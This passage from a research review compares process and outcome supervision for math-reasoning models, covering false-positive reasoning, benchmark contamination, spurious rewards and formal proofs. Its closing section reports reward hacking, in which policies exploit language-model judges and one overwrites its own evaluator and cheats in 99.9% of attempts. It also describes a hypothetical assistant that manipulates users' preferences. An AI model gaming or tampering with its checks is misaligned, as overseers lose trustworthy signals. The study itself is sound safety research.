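Three of the methods above started from the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, so their baselines can be compared. Each cell gives accuracy with final-answer rewards alone, then with the proposed method:

| Benchmark | PROF | PROGRS | GRPO-VPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 70.3 → 72.6 | 69.7 → 74.9 | 68.8 → 72.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 33.0 → 36.1 | 32.0 → 35.1 | 30.0 → 32.1 |
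| AMC 2023 | 44.5 → 50.3 | 52.0 → 59.0 | 46.9 → 55.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 9.0 → 10.6 | 8.7 → 12.0 | 18.3 → 15.0 |
| Minerva Math | 29.1 → 31.3 | 18.8 → 22.1 | – |

(The PROF column shows the version that filters only correct solutions by score. The PROGRS column compares eight solutions per problem with 16 for its baseline.)

The consistent gains on MATH and OlympiadBench are the best evidence that subordinate step scores help small policies. The largest gain in every column is on AMC 2023, where each problem is worth 2.5 points.

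The baselines differ between studies by as much as the methods improve on them. In the PROF study, plain GRPO scored 29.1% on Minerva Math and 33.0% on OlympiadBench, higher than PROGRS on the first (22.1%) and GRPO-VPS on the second (32.1%). The studies used different training problems and test settings, and these choices affected the results about as much as the step scores did.

The researchers who proposed these methods also tuned them. Wang, Zhu and colleagues tried eight weights for the progress signal. The best one's reported accuracy, 72.2%, matches their MATH test score, so they seem to have chosen the weight using the test problems. The choice matters little, since weights from 0.8 to 1.4 all gave at least 71.7%. The learning rate may matter more. Setlur and colleagues had shown that rewarding a policy's own progress acts, on average, like a higher learning rate. GRPO-VPS rewards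 something close to this, so part of its gain might come from faster learning, and the paper lists only one learning rate. Singh and colleagues show how large such an effect can be. They gained 0.8 to 1.7 points by choosing training problems of medium difficulty, but plain GRPO with twice the initial learning rate came within half a point of that.

The gains also shrink as policies grow. When the policy grew from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, PROF's best gain over GRPO fell from 3.0 to 1.8 points, and the gain from GRPO-VPS fell from 2.6 to 1.1 points. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, PROGRS beat one of its two DAPO baselines by 4.2 points on MATH-500 but trailed it by 9 points on AMC 2023. A PRM larger than the policy may pass on knowledge that the policy lacks, which would explain part of the trend. This cannot explain the whole trend, because GRPO-VPS uses no PRM, and PROF still gained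 about a point when a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM filtered solutions for the 7-billion-parameter policy.

DeepSeek warned that small models can be a poor guide to larger ones. Its early experiments with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, but it saw substantial gains after moving to models of 32 billion parameters or more. In another DeepSeek experiment, however, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-Math model trained by reinforcement learning scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-tuned version. Apart from the Phi-4 pilots, none of the comparisons above used a policy with more than 7 billion parameters. For models the size of R1, the main evidence on step rewards is still DeepSeek's account, which contains no figures.

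## Correct answers reached by wrong reasoning

In DeepMind's 2022 comparison on grade-school problems, models trained only on final answers reached a larger share of their correct answers through faulty steps than models trained to imitate human solutions. Researchers hardly tested this again until 2025. Since then, several groups have found that models trained on final answers produce many false positives, meaning correct answers reached by faulty reasoning. The measured share of correct answers that are false positives ranges from almost none to more than half, depending mainly on how hard the problems are and how strict the grader is. Training that penalises false positives usually lowers this share, but the reduction was small in the one large comparison graded by people.

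### How often it happens

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, had mathematics graduate students grade solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained with outcome-based rewards. On 146 olympiad-style problems, the models gave the correct answer 80.1% of the time, but the graders found the reasoning sound only 39.7% of the time. About half of the correct answers therefore came from flawed reasoning.

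Three other groups made similar measurements. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, had people grade 859 solutions with correct answers from two versions of the small model Qwen3-4B. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, used a language model to judge solutions with correct answers from three models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, used another language model to check solutions to MATH-500 problems against reference solutions.

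| Problems | Solutions written by | Judge | Flawed share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Various models | Gemini 2.5 Pro | "Extremely low" |
| MATH | Qwen3-4B | People | 14% |
| DAPO-Math (training problems) | Three models | Qwen3-32B | 20–40% |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-4B | People | 41% |
| Online forum, olympiad section | DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B | People | 42% |
| AMC 2023 | Qwen3-4B | People | 45% |
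| Chinese olympiad, preliminary round | DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B | People | 46% |
| OlympiadBench | Qwen3-4B | People | 53% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B | People | 100% (13 of 13) |

(The percentages for Qwen3-4B are calculated from the published counts. For the forum problems, the text by Guo and colleagues gives 57.7% as the flawed share, but their table shows that 57.7% is the sound share.)

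The closest measurement for newer models comes from physics. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 hard questions in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 (16%) contained a false step.

### Why the rates differ

Harder problems produce more false positives. The share of the Qwen3-4B solutions with flawed reasoning rises from 14% on MATH to 53% on OlympiadBench, and the Qwen team found the same trend in a manual check in 2025.

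Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, confirmed the effect of difficulty without relying on graders' judgment. They trained models with 124 million parameters on artificial grade-school problems, using only valid traces. The software that generates the problems records which quantities each step needs, so a program can check every step. On problems of up to 15 operations, the longest used in training, correct answers nearly always came with valid traces. On the hardest problems, which needed 23 operations, 31.6% of the correct answers had invalid traces. More than half of these traces had correct arithmetic but used the wrong quantities. All the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 22, so a faulty trace reaches the right answer by luck more often than in ordinary mathematics.

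The strictness of the grading matters as much as the difficulty of the problems. Guo and colleagues required a solution to have no logical gaps or unjustified conclusions. Olympiad problems often ask for the smallest or largest possible value, and a full solution must prove that nothing smaller or larger works. A model that finds the value without the proof fails this standard, which may explain why none of the 13 solutions with correct answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems passed. Yeadon and colleagues used a more lenient rule, counting any false statement as an error but not an omitted proof or a plausible claim without support.

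The instructions given to a judge can matter more than the choice of model. Wang and colleagues, in January 2026, and Mang and colleagues both used Gemini 2.5 Pro to check solutions to MATH problems that had reached correct answers. It flagged almost none of the solutions in Wang's study but 30% in Mang's. Mang and colleagues had asked it to look for "errors, logical flaws, or imprecise points", and their human graders rejected only 14% of the same solutions. The two studies also used different solutions, so the instructions may not explain the whole difference.

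The near-absence of false positives on MATH-500 is also a side result. Wang and colleagues wanted to contrast mathematics with reward models that choose the better of two responses, where a guess is right half the time. They give the mathematics figures only in a chart and attribute them to the large number of possible answers, which makes a lucky guess unlikely. This explanation fits MATH but not the high false-positive rates on AIME or OlympiadBench, which have just as many possible answers.

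In Mang and colleagues' own counts, human graders judged 93 of the 388 solutions that Gemini flagged (24%) to be sound. This contradicts their report that Gemini wrongly flagged very few solutions across all four of their datasets. Gemini did catch 295 of the 304 solutions that the graders judged flawed. Overall, it agreed with the graders on 88% of solutions, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.76, well above the 0.34 for DeepMind's two raters.

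Smaller judge models can be even stricter. Ding and colleagues tested judges on solutions with correct answers from ProcessBench. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Instruct caught 98% of the flawed solutions, but 31% of its flags were wrong, compared with 15% for Qwen3-32B, the judge used for the 20–40% estimate. The smaller models often flagged trivial matters, such as an unsimplified fraction.

### What goes wrong in these solutions

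Mang and colleagues sorted the false positives of a Qwen3-4B model trained on final answers into six classes:

| Class | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected conditions | Dividing by *x* without checking that it is not zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Generalising from a few cases | Testing *n* = 1, 2 and 3, then claiming a rule for all *n* | 21 |
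| "Miracle steps" | Writing the correct value after confused working that does not lead to it | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case needed | 18 |
| Errors that do not affect the answer | Finding *x* = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for its absolute value | 15 |

A lenient grader might forgive the neglected conditions and the harmless errors, which together make up 49 of the 131 cases. The other classes include plainly invalid arguments. In one problem, the task is to find where a point started, given that six rounds of a three-part process moved it to (−7, −1). The model treated each part as a whole round, so it undid two rounds instead of six. Any two rounds return a point to where it was, so the answer was still correct.

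The researchers suspected that miracle steps occur when a model can produce the answer without the reasoning. To test this, they made the model give only a final answer and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems where the model had produced a miracle step, compared with 63% of the problems with other false positives. AIME answers run from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the correct answer only about 6% of the time.

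Mang and colleagues consider memorisation from the training data a likely contributor, but acknowledge that the link is only a correlation. Puduppully and colleagues show that a model can also reach correct answers without valid working on problems it has never seen. They trained some models on traces copied from unrelated problems. These models still answered about 82% of newly generated problems correctly, mostly short ones, although none of their traces were valid. A miracle step could therefore come from a calculation that the model does not write down.

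Stronger models make the same kinds of mistake. Mang and colleagues chose 32 questions on which all the small model's correct answers had been false positives. People then graded one solution per question from each of four leading models of 2025. Among the correct answers, the reasoning was flawed in 4 of 29 for GPT-5, 8 of 27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 for o4-mini. These questions tend to produce false positives, so the rates are higher than on ordinary problems. The o4-mini solutions were also hard to assess because they were very brief.

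### What final-answer rewards do to the reasoning

Ding and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with final-answer rewards and tracked its correct solutions. Accuracy rose steadily, but the flawed share stayed at about 30%.

They also report that false positives are common early in learning and become rarer later. They base this on a simulation in which they sorted problems by how often a fixed model solved them and treated rarely solved problems as an early stage of learning. The simulation therefore shows that false positives are more common on problems that are hard for the model, but not that training removes them. In the real training run, the share of false positives did not fall.

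Ding and colleagues also argue that false positives are useful at first, because they give a weak policy some correct answers to learn from. When they penalised false positives as heavily as wrong answers, the policy improved more slowly at the start but reached higher accuracy on AIME 2024.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that final-answer rewards improve reasoning too. Let *p* be the share of a policy's solutions with sound reasoning, α the chance that a sound solution has the correct answer, and β the chance that a flawed one does. In GRPO, the average training signals are

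sound solutions: (1 − *p*)(α − β) / σ

flawed solutions: −*p*(α − β) / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If sound reasoning leads to correct answers more often (α > β), training makes sound solutions more likely on average.

This result does not imply that false positives become a smaller share of correct answers. Suppose a policy writes 50 sound solutions and 50 flawed ones, and 45 of the sound solutions and 10 of the flawed ones reach the correct answer. If training eliminated the solutions with wrong answers and made the rest more likely in equal proportion, the share of sound solutions would rise from 50% to 82%, as the theory predicts. But false positives would still make up 18% of correct answers (10 in 55). Their share falls only if training has some further effect, for example if sound methods carry over to other problems better than lucky ones.

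Wen and colleagues found some evidence that training on final-answer rewards can improve reasoning. They compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained on such rewards, giving each model up to 1,024 attempts at a problem. When they counted a problem as solved if any attempt had the correct answer, the base model caught up as the number of attempts grew. When they also required sound reasoning, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every number of attempts. Its advantage was small on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, and it showed no improvement on Minerva Math.

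In Wen and colleagues' own training run, the share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose steadily, but many flawed solutions remained after the policy had learned to answer the easier training problems almost perfectly. Ding and colleagues found a constant 30%, and the difference may come from the models or the judges. Wen and colleagues trained a larger model and used an 8-billion-parameter judge. They ran the judge several times on each solution and checked its verdicts by hand on some of the hardest problems.

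Ye and colleagues also found fewer flawed solutions after final-answer training than before it, though on different samples. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (April 2026) has a more sceptical title. Wen and colleagues did not test a policy trained on judgements of its reasoning, so their results show that final-answer rewards can improve on a base model, but not that they work as well as process supervision.

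### Rewards that penalise false positives

Ding and colleagues changed the reward to 1 for a sound solution, 0 for a false positive and −1 for a wrong answer. GRPO reinforces a solution only if its reward is above the group's average, so the effect on false positives changes as the policy improves. Suppose the policy generates two sound solutions to the pencil problem, one false positive and five wrong answers. The average reward is −3/8, so training reinforces the false positive. If the policy later generates five sound solutions, one false positive and two wrong answers, the average is 3/8 and training discourages the false positive. A reward based only on the final answer would reinforce it in both groups.

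With Qwen2.5-32B, the penalty lowered the flawed share of correct answers from 15.5% to 7.1% on AIME 2024 and from 10.9% to 1.7% on AIME 2025. Accuracy rose from 38.9% to 42.4% on AIME 2024 and from 29.5% to 33.5% on AIME 2025. However, Qwen3-32B both supplied the verdicts used to train the reward model and judged the results, so the policy may partly have learned to avoid what Qwen3-32B marks as flawed. People also checked 20 correct answers per model on each exam. On AIME 2024 they found four flawed solutions without the penalty and two with it, and on AIME 2025 they found one without it and none with it. These counts also fell, but the samples are too small to confirm the reduction.

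A side experiment weakens the case for tolerating false positives early on. With the 7-billion-parameter policy, the score was 32.1 without the penalty, 36.8 with the standard penalty, and 39.6 with a version that began discouraging false positives sooner.

A step reward can harm reasoning, as Ding and colleagues found in another side experiment. They rewarded the proportion of steps that came before the first error. The policy learned to write only the steps it was most likely to get right and leave out the rest, creating gaps that strict graders count as flaws.

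Mang and colleagues instead rewarded solutions according to a marking scheme for each problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the schemes, which give up to 10 points for things such as checking that a divisor is not zero or justifying each conclusion. It also marked sample solutions, and the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter reward model to reproduce its marks. They then trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on the reward model's marks and another on final answers.

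The policy trained on marking schemes did better on all four benchmarks. On AIME 2024, with 1,024 attempts per problem, it found at least one solution that Gemini judged fully sound for 62.6% of the problems, compared with 26.7% for the other policy. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, while errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. The researchers attribute the rise to longer solutions, which give more opportunities for small slips. These counts exclude solutions that Gemini gave full marks, so they may favour the policy that had learned to earn high marks.

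The human labels show a much smaller change. People found flaws in 152 of 403 correct answers (38%) from the policy trained on final answers, and in 153 of 457 (33%) from the one trained on marking schemes. The difference is about four percentage points with a standard error of over three, so it could be due to chance. With four attempts at each problem, the policy trained on marking schemes produced more sound solutions with correct answers (304 compared with 251), but it reached about as many correct answers by faulty reasoning.

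Mang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the benefit of marking schemes from that of a stronger teacher. Gemini is far more capable than the policy, and a plain score from it might have helped as much as a marking scheme. They did not test this because scoring steps directly would have taken about 200 calls to Gemini per problem, compared with one to write a marking scheme.

The same problem affects the experiment in *PRIME* (2026), a benchmark paper unrelated to the training method of that name. The experiment rewarded a correct answer only if a 120-billion-parameter model also classified the reasoning as consistent. Average accuracy rose from 37.1% to 41.7% for an 8-billion-parameter policy and from 43.2% to 47.1% for a 14-billion-parameter one.

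Process rewards can also change how a policy writes without changing its answers. *PAPO* (2026) compared a policy trained with process rewards to one trained with outcome rewards on OlympiadBench problems that both had solved. The process-trained policy explicitly checked its answer in 47.7% of cases, compared with 22.7% for the outcome-trained policy.

### Whether the 2022 gap has been reproduced

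Three studies compared the flawed share of correct answers after final-answer training with the share after training that also took the reasoning into account:

| Change to the training | Test problems | Judge | Final-answer rewards | With the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering solutions by step scores | Test set | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8% | 6% |
| Penalty for false positives | AIME 2024 | Qwen3-32B | 15.5% | 7.1% |
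| Penalty for false positives | AIME 2025 | Qwen3-32B | 10.9% | 1.7% |
| Marks from marking schemes | Four benchmarks | People | 38% | 33% |

All four differences are in the same direction as DeepMind's, but only the penalty for false positives produced a large one, and in that case the judge had also been used to train the reward model. Better policies also answer more of the hard problems, so the table may slightly understate the benefit.

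Whether process supervision produces more valid reasoning than outcome supervision depends on what the process reward measures. The methods in the table judged or scored the reasoning itself. In the July 2026 experiment on GSM8K, the process reward was given only for matching calculations, and training on steps alone produced fewer valid traces than training on final answers.

None of these studies repeats the 2022 comparison. The gap DeepMind found came mostly from imitating human solutions, while the recent studies changed the reward or the choice of solutions in reinforcement learning. Puduppully and colleagues ran the nearest recent test of imitation. Their models learned only from valid traces and still produced many false positives on problems longer than those in training, but the study did not include a policy trained on final answers for comparison.

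## Whether mathematics benchmarks can settle the question

Almost all the experiments so far used mathematics problems with short, known answers. Such problems can show which kind of supervision produces more correct answers to similar problems, as long as the models have not seen the test problems and still get many of them wrong. They provide weak evidence about other fields, and hardly any about whether process supervision makes models safer.

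### Why researchers use mathematics

To compare the two kinds of supervision, an experimenter has to judge outcomes and steps separately. In mathematics, a program can check final answers with almost no effort, and solutions divide naturally into steps that people can judge. Many laboratories also use the same problems and human labels, which makes results easier to retest. Uesato and colleagues contrast mathematics with computer chip design, where a program can measure a layout's area and power consumption but only an expert can judge the decisions behind it.

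The automatic check can misjudge answers. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards and found that rule-based checkers rarely accept a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, but on average reject 7% to 14% of correct ones, often because of formatting or notation. In one audit, four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference.

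Such errors can lower the accuracy of a policy trained on final answers. In one training study in the survey, accuracy was 54.5% when the researchers corrected the wrongful rejections and 51.8% when they did not. Most of the gains from adding step scores to a final-answer reward are about as large as that difference, so some of them might come from compensating for a faulty checker.

### Whether wrong steps spoil the answer

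In mathematics, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding correct answers mostly rewards sound steps too. Uesato and colleagues therefore expect the two kinds of supervision to agree more closely in mathematics than in other fields. An assistant rewarded for user satisfaction, for example, might get better ratings by manipulating its users.

A formula in Gupta and Joshi's survey makes this argument more precise. It measures how much a policy can learn from an imperfect check:

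J = 1 − (share of bad solutions accepted) − (share of good solutions rejected).

Let α be the chance that a soundly reasoned solution has the correct answer, and β the chance that a flawed one does. If "good" means soundly reasoned, J for a check of final answers is 1 − β − (1 − α), or α − β. The same difference appears in Wen and colleagues' analysis of GRPO.

If sound solutions succeed 90% of the time and flawed ones 20%, J is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. Training on final answers then favours sound reasoning, at roughly 70% of the speed possible with a perfect judge of reasoning. If manipulation earns a good rating 80% of the time and honest help 60%, J is −0.2 and training favours manipulation. Experiments on code generation with deliberately corrupted rewards fit the formula. However, the formula assumes that the policy cannot seek out the flaws that the check misses. A policy that can may learn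 much worse behaviour.

By this argument, the DeepMind study understates how much process supervision would improve reasoning in other fields. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI suspected the opposite bias, because they thought that MATH overemphasizes false positives, which would put an ORM at a disadvantage and exaggerate the PRM's lead.

The two views are compatible because they compare mathematics with different things. A good user rating may be easier to earn by bad means than a correct answer, while a one-digit answer is easier to reach by luck than a long piece of working software. The bias DeepMind describes also affects measurements of how sound the reasoning is, whereas the one OpenAI describes affects the number of correct answers. β also varies within mathematics. On the olympiad-style problems that Guo and colleagues graded, about half of the correct answers came from flawed reasoning,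 but the share is usually much lower on easier problems.

Mathematics may also make process supervision look better than it would in other fields, because people can usually tell whether a mathematical step is right. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that in fields where experts understand less, process supervision can compete with outcome supervision only if people's understanding improves.

The few direct tests in other subjects have had mixed results. OpenAI's PRM kept its lead on chemistry and physics exams, but these subjects resemble mathematics more than law or medicine do. Lee and colleagues later tested conventional PRMs and ORMs on 14 subjects and found that they did about equally well. Hou and colleagues found no consistent advantage for the PRM in programming or graduate-level science. There is therefore little reason to assume that the 5.8-point lead OpenAI measured on MATH would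 carry over to other subjects.

### Errors and leaks in the test problems

GSM8K contains more mistakes than the 1.7% its creators estimated, though later counts differ. *KisMATH* (2025) checked the problems where OpenAI's o3 model disagreed with the reference answer, and found 11 wrong answers and 9 ambiguous questions among 1,000 test problems, or 2%. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) took a sample of 300 problems and inspected each one that at least one of several models got wrong. They removed 26 problems and corrected one, which is 9% of the sample, although their text gives 5%. One of the faulty problems mentions ten stalls of cows at the start and twenty at the end.

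An error rate of 2% would affect about 26 of the 1,319 test problems, and a rate of 9% about 119. DeepMind's PRM beat its ORM by nine problems. A wrong reference answer counts against both reward models, so it is more likely to obscure a real difference than to create a false one.

Leaked test problems are a more serious concern. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K. Annotators shown one new problem among four old ones picked it out 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, and almost every version of Phi and Mistral did worse on them. The leading models of 2024 showed little or no drop. Even Phi-2, whose score fell by 6%, solved over half of the new problems, so it had not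 merely memorised answers.

For MATH-500, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested recall directly. They gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and counted how often they reproduced the rest word for word:

| Test | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
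| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems correctly when given only part of each question. On LiveMathBench, which came out after the model, it answered 2% correctly. Its training data almost certainly included many MATH-500 problems.

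### Gains from random rewards

In June 2025 Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. The model solved 49.4% of MATH-500 before training. The table shows how much each reward added:

| Reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct final answer | 29.1 |
| Match with the model's own majority answer | 27.1 |
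| Match with a wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random, half of all solutions | 21.4 |
| Answer placed in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

The uninformative rewards mostly failed with Llama and OLMo models. They also did little on AIME 2025, whose problems were newer than all the models. Their effect there ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 4.5.

Researchers disagree about how a random reward can help. The later conference version of *Spurious Rewards* points to GRPO's limit on how much each update can change a token's probability. If the probability can grow by at most 20% of its current value, a token at 0.5 can gain 0.1, but a token at 0.01 can gain only 0.002. Random rewards can therefore strengthen habits the model already has. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes its reasoning as code, which it does not run. Its solutions with code were right 60.9% of the time, against 28.0% for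 those without, and training raised the share with code from 65% to over 90%.

Wu and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to the model recalling stored answers. They generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, and only correct rewards produced steady improvement on these. They also found that much of the apparent gain came from the model adapting to the chat format, which had lowered its score before training. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, traced the recall to a few middle layers of the trained model and could strengthen or weaken it by adjusting neurons there. Qwen3-8B, a newer model, showed the same signs of having seen the test problems.

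Leaked problems may not fully explain the gains from random rewards. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, also obtained such gains with Llama and QwQ models. They calculate that the limit on updates is too weak to teach the model anything by itself, and that it instead concentrates the policy's probability on outputs that were already likely, which sometimes helps.

### Which comparisons are at risk

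Comparisons of a PRM and an ORM on the same solutions are fairly safe from contamination. If the policy has memorized problems, both scores rise, as Lightman and colleagues argued about their own study. They were also reassured that the PRM found correct solutions to some problems that GPT-4 rarely solved. That argument is weaker now, because a low solve rate doesn't show that problems were absent from the training data. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved only about half of MATH-500 before further training, although many of the problems were in its training data. The PRM's lead on exams newer than GPT-4's training data is better evidence that contamination doesn't explain its advantage.

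A reward model can also memorize answers. This would probably help an ORM more than a PRM, because an ORM only has to predict whether the answer is right. Memorization could therefore explain the near-ties between the Qwen team's PRM and ORM. This possibility does not weaken OpenAI's result, where the PRM won.

The reinforcement-learning studies of 2025 and 2026 are the most exposed to contamination. PROF, PROGRS and GRPO-VPS all trained Qwen2.5-Math models, and typically gained a few points over final-answer rewards, far less than random rewards can add. Recall should help both sides of each comparison, but a step reward might only bring out sooner what the model already knew. With the smaller model, PROF and PROGRS gained 2.2 and 3.3 points on Minerva Math, which Qwen models can hardly recite. But Yan and colleagues found that uninformative rewards changed scores sharply on that test too,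 so it may also be contaminated.

*Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and adding a run with meaningless rewards as a control. The PROF study nearly did both. It used random filtering as a control and included a Llama model among its policies, and it still found that filtering correct solutions by step scores helped. DeepMind and OpenAI used their own models, and Setlur and colleagues used Gemma, so the findings about Qwen do not apply directly to their results.

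### Scores near the ceiling

By 2026 the best models could solve nearly all the problems in both datasets. Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026) lists a top score of 96.4%, for Gemini 3 Pro, and the company says it no longer tests new models on the benchmark. Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500 Benchmark* gives GPT-5 99.4% at its high reasoning setting, while Vals AI gives it 96.0%. The two scores differ by 17 problems, so the details of testing now matter more than most differences between leading models.

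CodeSOTA, a site that compiles leaderboards, describes GSM8K as saturated for leading models, which score above 94%, but still useful for comparing small ones. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no reported MATH-500 score, though developers may have left it out for reasons other than saturation.

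A policy that scores 99.4% on MATH-500 gets only three problems wrong. That leaves too little room to show a gap as large as the one OpenAI found, where the PRM beat the ORM by 29 problems. Experimenters can still use a weaker policy, but the result may not apply to the models people use now.

Newer tests have their own drawbacks. Recent competitions are unlikely to have leaked, but they contain few problems. AIME 2026 has 30 and HMMT February 2026 has 33. Harder collections can have many errors. According to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), after a review of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems from the research group Epoch AI, 135 of its 350 problems were revised and 12 were removed, together 42% of the set.

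Generated problems avoid both leaks and small samples. Wu and colleagues' program can generate arithmetic problems of any length, and the software that Puduppully and colleagues used for their word problems also records which quantities each step needs. With these, researchers could measure final-answer error and trace error on tens of thousands of fresh examples without raters. But the problems involve only simple reasoning, so a result might not hold for problems that require insight.

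### Proofs instead of answers

A problem with a short answer tests only part of mathematics, and a model may find the answer without being able to justify it. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes how MathArena, a testing platform from ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, has added contests that require proofs:

| Contest | Problems | Who graded the proofs |
|---|---|---|
| IMC 2025 | 10 | MathArena's own experts |
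| Miklós Schweitzer 2025 | 10 | Official jury, unaware that a model wrote them |
| Putnam 2025 | 12 | Official jury, aware that models wrote them |
| USA Mathematical Olympiad 2026 | 6 | Several language models, then people |

GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, so even proof contests for the best high-school students are close to saturation. Models are less reliable on research-level mathematics, where they often claim to prove false statements.

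Human graders are still the most reliable judges of proofs but also the slowest, and language models used as judges can favour their own work. MathArena reports that small contests can track overall progress but cannot reliably rank models. Such contests also could not reliably detect a difference of a few points between process and outcome supervision.

Using proofs would also change what the comparison means. A proof has no separate answer that a program could check against a key, so grading it already means judging the reasoning. Outcome supervision would give one grade for the whole proof, and process supervision would also show where it goes wrong. Such an experiment would isolate the value of locating errors, as OpenAI's small-scale experiment tried to do, but with human verdicts instead of another model's.

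### What a proof checker would make possible

Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, can label steps without human work. People often write a Lean proof as a series of commands, each of which changes what remains to be proved. Lean rejects a command that breaks the rules and displays the remaining goals after it accepts one. The accepted commands are therefore valid steps, and the first rejection shows where the attempt failed.

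These labels cover only what the formal version expresses. Gupta and Joshi stress that Lean checks the proof of the formal statement, not whether that statement matches the intended problem. In the pencil problem, Lean would accept the equation 12 + 3 = 15 from the false positive, and could reject the step only if the formal version stated what the 15 counts. One audit of five formal benchmarks reported 4,833 defects, including statements with no content and others that could not be proved.

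Models are getting better at translating mathematics into Lean, but they still fail on some of it. *AutoformBench* (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra, on 341 tasks of turning textbook mathematics into Lean. All nine completed the same 129 tasks, and no model completed any of another 59. Formal proofs can also be expensive. *Beyond Benchmarks* cites systems that cost over $50 per problem.

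In a new comparison, researchers could train three copies of one policy on the same formal statements. The first would earn a reward only for a finished proof. The second would also earn a reward for each accepted command, and the third would instead earn the extra reward for each goal it completes. The third copy is necessary because rewarding every accepted command could lead a policy to pad its proofs with valid but useless commands, as policies trained on PRM scores padded their solutions in 2024. With thousands of statements, equal computing budgets and no human labels, researchers could detect small differences between the copies and see how these change with the length and difficulty of a proof.

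This experiment could not test whether process supervision reduces false positives. Lean accepts a finished proof only if every step is valid, so trace error is zero under every kind of reward. To study false positives, the researchers would have to generate ordinary written solutions with the trained policies and have people grade them. *LeanPRM* offers some evidence that formal labels carry over to other proofs, since its verifier chose correct ones slightly more often than chance.

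### Tampering and hidden reasons

The main safety argument for process supervision concerns models that interfere with their own feedback. Uesato and colleagues imagine an assistant that deals with the same user many times. If training rewards the user's overall satisfaction, the assistant can gain by steering the user towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If the user instead judges each action on its own, the assistant might still influence the user, but training would not encourage it to, because a later change in preferences does not increase the reward for the action that caused it.

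A developer could instead keep outcome supervision and penalise tampering, but this works only when somebody notices the tampering. Uesato and colleagues say that experiments had not yet tested their argument. GSM8K and MATH cannot test it, because a policy in these experiments only writes solutions and cannot change the answer key or how the rater judges future problems.

Policies have nevertheless learned to exploit weak judges in mathematics, including judges of reasoning. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a policy learned to exploit a language-model judge that accepted stock openings, until 94% of the policy's outputs were the words "Thought Process:". In another study, training on a PRM's scores cut accuracy on GSM8K from 71.1% to 31.2%. These results suggest that process supervision is not inherently safe, because a policy can exploit flaws in how steps are judged as well as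 in how outcomes are measured.

Some training environments let a policy alter its judge, rather than only exploit it. In one that the survey covers, the policy could overwrite the program that evaluated it, and it ended up cheating in 99.9% of its attempts and solving 1.2% of the tasks. Comparing process and outcome supervision in an environment like that would test the safety argument far more directly than another mathematics benchmark would.

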